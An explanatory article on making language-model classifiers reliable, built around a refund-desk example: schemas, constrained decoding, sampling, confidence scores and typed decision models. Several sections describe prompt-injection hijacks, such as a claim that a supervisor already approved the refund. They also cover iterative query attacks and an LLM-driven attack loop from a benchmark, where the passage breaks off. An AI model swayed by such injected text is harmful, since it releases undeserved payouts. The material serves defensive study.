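# Output schemas, repeated sampling and confidence limits in language-model classifiers

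## The classifier, its verdict and the ways a verdict can be wrong

A language-model classifier is software that passes a text to a language model and gets back one label from a short, fixed list. Companies use them to sort support tickets, filter spam, choose the next tool for an automated agent and check the output of other models. Older text classifiers needed labelled training examples for every new task, but a language model needs only a question and a list of labels in plain English. This makes the classifier quick to build and easy to trust too early. Usually a program acts on the label without anyone reading it.

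Developers use three controls to make a language-model classifier's labels more dependable. They restrict the possible answers with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values an output may contain. They ask the same question several times and compare the answers. They also set confidence limits, either by capping the confidence score a model may report or by sending doubtful cases to a person.

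### A refund desk

An online shop might use a model to classify refund claims. A customer writes a few sentences about what went wrong. The shop's program sends them to the model, asks whether the claim qualifies under the shop's rules, and supplies three options, each with a short name and a written definition. *Approve* means that the goods were faulty and the customer claimed within 30 days, *refuse* means that the rules exclude the claim, and *refer* means that a member of staff should look at it. The model might return *approve* with a confidence of 0.94. The label and the number together are the verdict, and the program uses it to decide whether to pay, send a refusal or add the claim to a queue. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) starts from a similar case, in which a customer charged twice for a subscription wants the money back today and a support system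 has to determine which team should handle the message and how urgent it is.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes an output distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one. The sampling temperature T controls how much the draw varies. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that each label is a single token and the model gives *approve* a probability of 0.6, *refuse* 0.3 and *refer* 0.1. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing *approve* approaches 1.

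The prompt is everything the model receives, including the system message, where the developer sets standing instructions. The customer's claim reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the shop's question. In prompt injection, someone who controls part of the input exploits this by adding words that the model treats as instructions or as settled facts about the decision. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026), a study of manipulated decision models, cites a 2022 workshop paper by Perez and Ribeiro that describes such attacks.

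### Four failures

The most basic failure is an answer the program cannot read, which causes a visible error. For example, the program expects one of three words, but the model writes only that the customer seems to have a fair case and that it would lean towards paying. Or the model offers a partial refund, which the shop does not give.

A verdict can also change from call to call. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, two identical requests produce the same label with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the shop would treat the same customer in two different ways more often than not. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises agreement to about 0.65, and at zero sampling no longer causes disagreement. But lowering the temperature gives the shop no more information about the claim, and if *approve* is wrong, the shop now gets that wrong label every time.

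A wrong verdict in valid form is harder to notice. Suppose a customer claims on day 34, and the model fails to connect two dates in the message and returns *approve*, 0.94. The program can read this verdict, and a second call may well repeat it. The shop then pays a claim it should have refused, which is a fail-open error. Refusing a claim it should have paid would be a fail-closed error. The two are rarely equally harmful, and a shop that measures only total accuracy will miss the difference.

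In a second version of the day-34 claim, the customer adds a sentence saying that a supervisor has already checked the dates and granted the refund. The model returns *approve*, 0.94. This is a hijack: injected text has changed the verdict to the label the attacker wants. The output is identical to that of the honest mistake, so no check that looks only at the output can tell them apart. A shop can estimate its rate of honest mistakes from last month's claims and budget for them. Past claims are a less reliable guide to hijacks, because an attacker chooses which claims to send and sends more of whatever worked.

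Injected text hijacks a verdict only if it produces the answer the attacker chose. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models, counts hijacks separately from all attacks that change the answer, and the hijack count is always lower. In the refund shop, an attack that changes *refuse* to *refer* has still failed, because a person now reads the claim.

Each control was designed for one of these failures. Schemas deal with answers the program cannot read. Repeated sampling deals with answers that change from call to call, by taking the most common one. Confidence limits deal with honest mistakes, on the assumption that a model's confidence is lower when it is wrong. None of the controls was designed for hijacks, so each has to be tested to see whether it helps against them.

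### Two kinds of system

The shop can build its classifier in two ways. The first is to use a general language model, the kind that also writes essays and code, with a schema that requires the reply to be a small record whose label field allows only three values. Software can enforce the schema while the model is writing. If the shop adds a confidence field, the model will write a number there. That number is stated confidence, and the model generates it like any other text. Where the provider exposes the output distribution, the shop can read the label probability from it instead.

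The alternative is a typed decision model, which takes unstructured input and returns a probability for each option the caller supplies, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in mid-September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the founder's launch post, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

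Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, prints a full request, and the refund desk can use the same format. The "state" field holds the material to judge, which for the refund desk is the claim. The "instructions" field holds the question, and the "criteria" field lists and defines the options. The response gives the chosen option, a probability for every option, and a separate confidence figure. Ordinary code then branches on the result. In Copes's example, the program sends a price list to a would-be sponsor if two answers meet its conditions and otherwise leaves the message for a manual reply. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, explains that Jev also takes yes-or-no questions and ratings on a scale, and that one request can carry many questions about the same text.

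Jev gained a million users within a few days of its launch, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*. Larger companies followed with their own products within weeks. On 6 October, OpenAI released its Decisions API, an interface that other programs can call. Willison (2026), in *Release*, found it very similar in shape to Jev, with the same three question types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, describes the API's purpose as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring text and images against a rubric. OpenAI made the API generally available on 22 October. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an early customer, the document-storage company Box, which uses the service to route business documents and applies the third control by sending "lower-confidence cases to reviewers".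 Microsoft had released its own model by 13 October, and Google released its on 11 November. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise the Google model's decisions as fast, calibrated and multimodal. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right.

TypeSafe claims a new architecture and a new training method, but at least two of these systems are built from language models. Microsoft made its model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, to score all the options in a single pass, as Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. OpenAI built its service with GPT-6 Luna, one of its general models, according to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). In both systems, the part that takes in the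 customer's claim comes from a language model, and only the way the answer comes out has changed. There is no obvious reason why that change should make the model less open to persuasion by what it is given.

Decision models do offer a cleaner number, but the shop has to know which number it is using. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, the documentation for a decision model inside a data-warehouse product, shows a document that the model labels an invoice with a probability of 0.996 and a confidence of 0.976, and warns that the two values are "not interchangeable". The probability belongs to the chosen option. The confidence depends on how the rest is spread over the other options. The published figures fit a standard formula to several decimal places:

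confidence = 1 − H / ln n, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here n is the number of options, p stands for each option's probability, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. For the invoice, H is 0.0262 and ln 3 is 1.0986, so the confidence is 0.976. The gap between probability and confidence is small there, but it grows quickly for less certain verdicts. If the refund model gives *approve* 0.80 and each of the other options 0.10, the confidence is 0.42. If it gives *approve* 0.80, *refuse* 0.20 and *refer* 0, the confidence is 0.54. A shop with a threshold of 0.75 would pay both claims if its program uses the probability and neither if it uses the confidence.

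### What "can't hallucinate" can mean

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". When people say a language model hallucinates, they usually mean it makes something up, such as a court case, a quotation or an order number. Jev has no means of writing any of these, nor can it cite a nonexistent refund policy or return a fourth label. Almeida's narrower claim, that the model never makes type errors, is also sound as far as it goes, and the launch post notes that a single counter-example would refute it.

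A valid label can still be false. Returning *approve* for the day-34 claim amounts to stating that the claim meets the definition of *approve*, which is as false as it would be in a chatbot's sentence. Picking one of the three labels at random would also never produce a type error, but it would be an unreliable way to decide refunds. As Neely (2026) notes in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, once a model can return only fixed labels, "no hallucinations" comes close to "a definitional guarantee".

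The list can even force an error, because any label the model picks is wrong if no option fits the claim. This is one reason for the shop to have *refer*, and Snowflake's example of choosing a tool for a request includes a *none* option for the same purpose. Another drawback is that a label alone gives no reasons. A general model can state reasons, and a reader may notice a strange one, even though the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Willison complains that if Jev marks a message as spam, nothing in the response shows which part of the message led to that label.

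TypeSafe also claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated. This is an empirical claim about how often verdicts at each probability level turn out right on a particular set of inputs, and the fixed list of options does not guarantee it. Good calibration on ordinary refund claims would not establish how well calibrated the probabilities are on refund claims written to deceive the model.

### Who writes what, and who attacks

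Whether the shop should worry depends on who controls each part of the request. In the basic case, the customer writes only the claim, and the shop writes the question, the option names, the definitions and the program that acts on the verdict. The attacker is a customer who wants the verdict *approve* and can write anything in the claim. If the shop accepts photographs, the attacker also controls those, which can contain text.

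A customer who lies about a broken kettle is committing ordinary fraud, and a classifier that receives only the claim has little evidence with which to detect it. Injected text is meant to influence the decision directly, for instance by stating that the decision has already been made. The distinction is not always clear, and the shop needs evidence from outside the claim to deal with either.

In real systems, outsiders often write part of what the developer regards as its own instructions. A marketplace might paste each seller's returns policy into the definitions, and a program that chooses among tools might use descriptions that the tools' makers wrote. *DecisionRobust* found that, against Jev and three other models, injected text was more effective in the material to be judged than in the instructions, while two models showed the reverse. A developer therefore cannot assume that one place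 is safer than the other.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The least informed are unaware of the safeguards and write for a generic chatbot, perhaps demanding a particular sentence in reply, which a classifier limited to three labels cannot produce. Others know that the shop uses fixed labels and a confidence threshold, so they can accept the format and try to get *approve* with high confidence.

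The most dangerous attackers can query the model, so they can try a wording, look at the verdict and try again. The shop may unintentionally let them do this if it answers small claims within seconds. If the model is a public product, anyone with an account can also guess the shop's question, rebuild the request and practise in private. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven decision models on a text labelled as containing a real credential, such as a password. For each model, 15 to 18 queries were enough to find an added sentence that changed the answer to "placeholder or test". At Jev's launch price, 18 queries of 500 tokens each would cost less than a twentieth of a cent.

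## Defining the allowed verdicts and enforcing them

The labels are only one part of the refund shop's schema. Suppose the shop uses a general language model and asks for each reply in JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields. The model writes the fields in this order:

| Field | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| quotes | up to three passages copied from the claim |
| reasoning | free text of at most 600 characters |
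| fault | *yes*, *no* or *not stated* |
| days | days between purchase and claim: a whole number from 0 to 3,650, or empty if the claim does not give them |
| verdict | *approve*, *refuse*, *refer* or *insufficient evidence* |
| confidence | a whole number from 0 to 100 |

The shop's program depends most on the closed list in the verdict field, because it has one branch of code for each option and none for anything else. The original list had three options. The fourth, *insufficient evidence*, covers a claim that leaves out something the rules need, such as the date of purchase, and lets the program ask the customer for it. Without this option, the model has to guess the date or refer the claim to a member of staff, who can only write back and ask. To keep the two options from overlapping, the shop has to limit *refer* to claims that state everything the rules need but that the rules do not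 settle. Developers should not expect a model to give an answer like *insufficient evidence* unprompted. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, tested five open-weight typed decision models, and only one of them can return "insufficient evidence" in place of a decision.

The numeric ranges rule out impossible values, such as a claim made minus four days after purchase, but they have to include every value that could be true, even those that lead to a refusal. *Approve* requires a claim within 30 days, so a developer might limit the days field to 0 to 30. On the day-34 claim, a model that writes numbers digit by digit would write 3, the software would block the 4, and the field would end up as 3 or 30. Either value would make a late claim look valid.

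Rules can also tie fields together. The shop might allow *approve* only if the fault field is *yes* and the days field is 30 or less. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, has if-then-else keywords for this. If software enforces the rule during generation, the order of the fields matters. When the facts come first, a 34 in the days field rules out *approve*. But if the model writes *approve* first, it can then only enter a number up to 30, even if the correct number is 34. If the provider cannot enforce such rules, ordinary code can check them after the reply arrives.

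### Reasons before verdicts

The quotations and reasoning come before the verdict because a language model computes each token from the tokens before it, so nothing it writes after the verdict can change the verdict. For the day-34 claim, the model has to copy both dates and work out the gap between them before it reaches the verdict field.

There is some evidence that asking for intermediate judgments before the verdict helps. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested how well general language models detect attacks in a set of 929 messages to chatbots, 159 of which were attacks. In their schema, the model gives a draft category and a level of harm, critiques its draft, and then returns a verdict. They compared this with the prompt in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence score. Every model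 had a higher F1 with their schema. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). The direct prompt still had a lower F1 when it included a field for an explanation.

The comparison changes more than the order of the fields. The GovTech prompt also contains a detailed guide to telling attacks from legitimate requests, which could account for much of the gain, and the paper gives the differences in F1 only as a chart. When Le and colleagues switched on the models' own hidden reasoning in addition to the required steps, F1 fell on every model they compared. Writing out reasons also takes time. The GovTech classifiers needed 1.4 to 5.9 seconds per message, much longer than Jev. With a typed decision model, the shop can instead ask about the fault and the dates separately.

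### Names and definitions

Azizi and colleagues found that changing an option's name while its definition stayed correct altered decisions in models that read the name. Only the shop's own trusted code should therefore write the schema, and the names should stay out of the model's input. The code builds the question from the definitions and uses each name only to look up its definition and report the answer. A general language model has to write something, so it can write a neutral letter that the code translates back into *approve* or *refuse*. The definitions still reach the model, so a marketplace should not assemble them from its sellers' text. The examples below use *approve* and *refuse* because words are easier to follow than letters.

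### From schema to token mask

Stating a schema in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the output will follow it. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking, at each generation step, every token that would violate it.

The software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted string. In the refund schema, one rule lists the four verdicts and another puts the fields in order, with the required braces, colons and commas. The software then turns the grammar into an automaton, a machine that reads text one piece at a time and records its position in the grammar. A fixed set of positions is enough for a flat list of words, but JSON allows records inside records, so general-purpose software uses a push-down automaton, which also keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Before the automaton reads the text, a lexer groups the characters into units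 such as numbers and quoted strings.

At each step, the model computes its output distribution as usual, and the automaton supplies the set of valid tokens. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define these as the tokens that leave at least one way to finish the text correctly. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is the mask, and divides what remains by its sum so that the probabilities again add up to one, which is renormalisation:

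p′(t) = p(t) / Z for a valid token t, and 0 for any other token

Here p(t) is the model's probability for the token and Z is the sum of p over all valid tokens. The software draws a token from p′, moves the automaton forward and repeats until the record is complete. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits the labels into pieces and the model has just opened the verdict field. The valid tokens include "app", "ref" and "ins". If the software draws "ref", the next mask leaves "use" and "er", because *refuse* and *refer* both begin with "ref".

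Speed is no longer a good reason to leave a schema unenforced. Checking every token at every step is slow, since vocabularies now run from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, but Li and colleagues' method does most of the work in advance. It computes masks for JSON up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and the model then generates text almost as fast as it would without a schema. Enforcement can even save time, because where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name, software can insert it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured 6 to 10 milliseconds per token for a library that does this, against 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints.

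### Asking, retrying and enforcing

A shop that does not want to enforce its schema can ask for JSON in the prompt. It can also check each reply against the schema in code and repeat the request if the reply fails. If replies are independent and each is valid with probability q, this takes 1/q calls on average. At q = 0.9 that is 1.1 calls, and on average one claim in a thousand fails three times in a row. Retrying works only if the replies vary, and at a temperature of zero the same request will usually produce the same invalid reply.

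How often each method produces valid output depends heavily on the schema. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software and measured how many each system accepted and, among those accepted, how often the output complied. The table gives their results from early 2025 for three of the schema collections.

| | Function calls: accepted | complied | Easy GitHub schemas: accepted | complied | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | complied |
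|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100% | 90% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 90% | 96% | 60% | 69% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 69% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 30% | 97% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 100% | 8% | 88% | under 1% | – |

The team ran the open-source libraries Guidance and XGrammar with a small Llama model of about one billion parameters, so their rows are not strictly comparable with those for the two commercial services. The commercial services rejected most of the harder schemas and almost always complied with the ones they accepted, while the libraries accepted more and failed more often. For a refund desk, an outright rejection is the better failure because the developer sees it before any customer does.

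A library can also enforce a schema incorrectly. Geng and colleagues call an engine over-constrained if it blocks output that the schema allows and under-constrained if it lets through output that the schema forbids. They ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through forbidden output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Guidance blocked valid output in seven categories, and another library, Outlines, did so in 16. An over-constrained engine is the greater danger to the shop, because an ordinary check afterwards will catch forbidden output but won't reveal that the engine has removed a valid option.

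Newer tests suggest that large schemas remain difficult. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the enforcement modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only a subset of JSON Schema. On a 369-field schema for company filings, the share of valid outputs stayed at 0% with enforcement switched on. The refund schema is much simpler, with six fields. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, yet none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The benchmark also tested schema enforcement on three models, using 115 tasks. Enforcement raised the pass rate by almost ten points for two Gemini models but lowered it from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4, and value accuracy hardly changed. A shop should therefore keep its own validator even when the provider promises enforcement.

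The mask guarantees that the text so far can still become a valid record, but the model may run out of tokens before it finishes. If it runs out during the reasoning field, the program receives an incomplete record with no verdict. A truncated reply can also be mistaken for a bad answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's implausibly low early score of 0.272 came from cutting off the model's thinking. The shop should cap the length of the reasoning and set the token limit above the longest record the schema allows.

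Models also decline some requests, and some providers reject an input before it reaches the model. Such cases can be very rare. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made 88,930 calls to five systems that sorted news articles and film reviews, and only eight calls, seven of them about the same article, produced no valid answer. A refund desk that receives threats or descriptions of injuries might see more. The program should treat a missing verdict as *refer*, because if it paid by default, a customer could get a refund by writing something that the model refuses to process.

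### Probability that the mask discards

Renormalisation turns a label's probability into its share of the total probability of the allowed labels. Suppose an early version of the schema allows only *approve* and *refuse*, each a single token. For one claim, the model gives *approve* a probability of 0.03, *refuse* 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.96. The mask removes the 0.96, so Z is 0.04, and *approve* rises to 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. For another claim, the model gives *approve* 0.72 and *refuse* 0.24, so Z is 0.96 and *approve* rises to 0.72 / 0.96, which is also 0.75.

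The program receives the same number for both claims, but that number describes only one in 25 of the replies the model might have begun for the first claim, and 24 in 25 for the second. The first claim's missing probability may be harmless, for instance if the model tends to begin with "The claim" or with a capital letter, or it may belong to a question about when the customer bought the kettle. Either way, the program no longer receives any sign that the two options had a low probability. With validate-and-retry, the first claim would take 25 calls on average, and someone would probably notice.

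If the provider exposes the output distribution, the shop's code can record Z for each verdict and refer claims with a low value. The shop can also run the model without a mask to see what it writes, then adjust the prompt or the list of options until Z is close to 1 on ordinary claims. Adding *insufficient evidence* as an option can shift some of the probability from invalid outputs to a valid one.

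The same loss can occur without a mask when a developer reads label probabilities from a partial list of tokens. Two of the systems that Yao and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, answered with an option letter and returned probabilities for only the five most likely first tokens. The team added up the probabilities of each letter's different spellings, gave any option missing from the five a probability of practically zero, and rescaled the options to sum to one. In their main run on news articles, 43% of Kimi-K3's answers to articles without injected text had only one option among the five tokens, so the calculation gave that option a probability of almost exactly 1. It would have done so whether the letter's own probability was 0.95 or 0.40, although many of those answers may well have been near certain.

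The team checked how much this could matter by assigning the unseen probability in the way least favourable to their conclusions, and their main results on attacks barely changed. Those results are averages, so they are less reassuring for a company that acts on individual verdicts. The newer interfaces don't solve the problem either. According to Yao and colleagues, the documentation for OpenAI's Decisions API, Microsoft's model and Jev does not explain how the providers compute the probabilities, so a developer who sees 0.75 cannot work out what Z was.

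### Openings that lead to the wrong verdict

A second distortion appears when a label takes more than one token. Suppose the model begins its answer with "app" 40% of the time and completes *approve* in 90% of those cases. The other 60% of the time it begins with "ref", and it completes a valid label, *refuse* or *refer*, in only 10% of those cases. It usually writes "und" after "ref", because *refund* is a natural way to say yes at a refund desk.

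Without a mask, the model produces *approve* with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and either *refuse* or *refer* with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the shop discarded invalid replies, 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%, of the remaining verdicts would be *refuse* or *refer*. This is true conditioning, which restricts the model's own distribution to valid answers. Step-by-step masking leaves the probabilities of the two openings at 0.6 and 0.4, because both can still lead to a valid label. Once the software has drawn "ref", the mask blocks "und", so the model must complete *refuse* or *refer*. Masking therefore makes 60% of the verdicts deny or delay the refund, although 90% of the model's unmasked replies would have been *refund* or *approve*.

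Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out the general form of the error. To sample correctly, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the text ends up valid if the model continues freely from there:

q(t) = p(t) c(t) / Σ p(s) c(s)

Here c(t) is that chance, and the sum runs over all tokens s. Masking replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero, so an opening with a one-in-a-million chance of a valid ending counts the same as one that always leads to a valid ending. In one demonstration, the team asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it did so about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1 but only 00000 among strings starting with 0. With masking, the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Parser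 Already Knows* that a model with no preference between the digits should produce 00000 one time in 17, since the grammar allows 17 strings, but that with masking it does so half the time.

Computing c exactly is impractical for long outputs. Validate-and-retry avoids the problem, because repeated draws from the same prompt follow the correct distribution, but it is very slow when valid replies are rare. Park and colleagues proposed sampling repeatedly and learning from each attempt how much probability lies on dead ends. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once per grammar to estimate c. On average, their full version brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. Park and colleagues' method could take up to 20 times as long as masking.

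A refund desk with only four labels needs none of these techniques. If each label is a single token, such as a letter, it can't have a misleading opening, and masking gives the same result as true conditioning as long as the model is equally likely to finish the record properly after each letter. If the desk prefers words and its provider exposes the necessary probabilities, it can compute the probability of each complete label and divide by the total. Neither method restores the probability lost in the first example. In the second example, true conditioning still discards 58% of the model's replies, most of which were the word *refund*.

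### Whether a required format lowers accuracy

Many developers worry that forcing a model to write JSON makes it get more answers wrong. Much of this concern comes from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which compared free-text answers with progressively stricter formats. Strict formats tended to hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help with classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on a medical diagnosis dataset with Google's JSON mode on. *Let Me Speak Freely?* suggests that limiting the possible answers leaves fewer ways to choose wrongly.

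Will Kurt, writing for the software company .txt, replied that year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the losses. Geng and colleagues then tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three reasoning tasks from that debate, using Kurt's prompts and placing a reasoning field before the answer. None of the four libraries they tried lowered accuracy on any task. The largest gain was on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.8%.

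However, a loss could come from either the instruction to use a format or the mask that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately on six open-weight models, with questions in mathematics, science and logic. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it with the instruction alone. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing from the instruction or even improved. The science questions are the closest of the three tasks to a refund verdict because they offered four fixed choices, and only 7 of their 48 comparisons were significant.

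Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer. Masking divides the answer's probability by Z at each step, and Z never exceeds 1. The days field limited to 30 breaks the last condition. In experiments on eleven open models, enforcement generally matched or improved accuracy. Restricting answers to plausible values, such as exactly four letters for a four-letter puzzle, helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone and raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

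The proof is sound, but it treats an unreadable reply and a wrong verdict as equally bad, and a wrong verdict is worse for the refund shop. In the "ref" example, suppose that *approve* is correct. Masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40, consistent with the proof, but also raises the probability of a wrong but valid verdict from 0.06 to 0.60. Without masking, the program would have caught most of the failures because it could not read them. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, identifies this case as its main concern, calling it "wrong answer, valid schema". It adds that a rigid schema can deprive a model with fewer than three billion parameters of space for intermediate work.

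In some tests, the mask lowers accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models*, from November 2026, reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy result) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gained from enforcement in the tests by Geng and colleagues. The proof does not exclude a loss, since a mask that also covers the reasoning can change the reasoning, and a lenient scorer may accept answers that a strict program would reject. The two Llama results show that the effect of enforcement can't be predicted from the model alone. The prompt, the schema and the scoring method matter at least as much.

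Enforcing the format probably reduces accuracy only slightly for a short verdict from a recent commercial model, and the closed list may even improve it. The shop can check by running a few hundred past claims three ways: in free text, with the format only requested, and with the format enforced. The last two should use the same prompt. The shop should count unreadable replies, fail-open errors and fail-closed errors separately. If free text is clearly better, the model can reason freely in one call, and a second call can put the answer into the schema. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Lee and colleagues. However, in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, the second call occasionally introduced new errors, which slightly lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

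## What a fixed set of verdicts denies an attacker and what it leaves open

Besides making the refund shop's verdicts readable, a closed list of options limits what a dishonest customer can send through the classifier to the systems behind it, however cleverly they write their claim.

### How much a verdict can carry

Let X be the customer's text and Y the verdict that reaches the shop's program. Information theory measures how much Y can reveal about X with a quantity called mutual information:

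I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the verdict, now measured in bits by taking logarithms to base 2. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once the text is known, for example because of random sampling. H(Y | X) is never negative, and H(Y) reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all k options are equally likely. A verdict therefore carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1.58 bits for the shop's original three options and 2 bits for the four it has now. A single character of ordinary text usually takes up 8 bits, so a verdict is too small to hold a web address, a line of code or an instruction to another program.

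This argument requires no assumptions about the model, which may be entirely under the attacker's influence. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this is useful because nobody can derive a helpful bound from a language model's output distribution, but ordinary code after the model can restrict the possible outputs, and the number of those outputs then determines the capacity.

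The bound is most valuable when a more powerful system acts on the answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and call tools such as email. Information-flow control labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it, and blocks any action that would break a policy about those labels. In the paper's system, an isolated model with no tools reads an untrusted email and gives an answer of a fixed type. The system ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to closed lists to free text. A policy can then let the agent take a serious action based on a yes-or-no answer, because the email's influence is limited to 1 bit, but not based on free text from the same email.

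*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on agents that shop, schedule meetings and fix software bugs. The model that read untrusted text could pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and items from closed lists. Without this restriction, attacks succeeded in 32% of shopping cases, 63% of scheduling cases and 99% of bug-fixing cases; with it, none did. In the scheduling test, for instance, the attacker's email asked for the user's private calendar, a request that a list of meeting times cannot convey. The shopping and scheduling agents did their jobs as well as before, but the bug fixer's success rate fell from 68% to 45%, probably because the wording of a bug report helps in finding the bug.

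### Where the guarantee ends

The limit applies to each verdict separately. Suppose a developer carelessly includes another customer's 16-digit card number in the prompt. The number has 10¹⁶ possible values, or about 53 bits, so an attacker who receives one of four labels per claim needs at least 27 claims to extract it. If the shop had kept three options and showed customers the probability of each to two decimal places, a single reply could take 5,151 forms and carry 12.3 bits, so five claims might be enough.

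Free text removes the guarantee altogether. In the refund schema, the fields for the fault, the days, the verdict and the confidence allow about 4.4 million combinations, which is about 22 bits, or less than three 8-bit characters. The reasoning field allows 600 characters. Even if the schema limits these to the 95 printable ASCII characters, the field can hold 600 × log₂ 95, or about 3,940 bits, enough for roughly a hundred words. The quotes field is even easier to exploit, because its purpose is to copy the customer's own words.

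Whether this matters depends on what reads those fields. A second model might summarise the day's claims for a manager, or a staff web page might turn any address in the reasoning into a working link. The shop can still let the model write its quotations and reasons before the verdict, as long as code deletes them from the record that other software receives. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let free text from untrusted parts of a web page reach their agent only after the user has approved it. Long lists need a limit too, and Jacob and colleagues cap their length because a long enough series of small numbers can spell out a message.

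### The one word the attacker needs

A customer who wants an undeserved refund needs only the word *approve*, not links or code, and that word passes any filter for invalid labels. The capacity bound limits how many different verdicts the classifier can return, but not which one it returns. The number of bits is also unrelated to the money at stake, since the same word can release £20 for a kettle or £2,000 for a laptop.

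Nikolić and colleagues distinguish control-flow attacks, which change the agent's plan, from data-flow attacks, which feed a wrong value of the right type into a legitimate plan. No control-flow attack succeeded in their tests. For data-flow attacks, they assume that the attacker can make the isolated model return any value the type allows, such as *yes* to the question of whether a software issue is critical. They expect this mostly to make the agent less useful, but treat it as a security problem when the agent must choose among several items and the attacker can make it choose the wrong one. At a refund desk, a wrong value does direct harm because the program pays refunds based on it.

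Jacob and colleagues likewise say that their method does not prevent deception. Their shopping agent had some protection because it converted each product review into two scores out of ten and took the median across reviews, which left one dishonest reviewer with little effect. A refund verdict usually lacks this protection because it rests on one claim by one author.

### Twelve ways to change a valid verdict

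*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of attacks on valid verdicts of any benchmark. It contains 862 questions from 71 scenarios, including support requests, content moderation and checks on an agent's use of tools. Of these, 334 are yes-or-no questions, 357 offer a list of options and 171 ask for a rating on a scale. The researchers attacked version 1.13.0 of Jev in twelve ways.

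For most methods, a language model wrote the attacks. It received the question, the correct answer and the results of earlier attempts, and proposed up to 24 edits per round. The software sent each edit to Jev and scored the response. For questions with options, the score was

loss = (highest probability of any wrong option) − (probability of the correct option)

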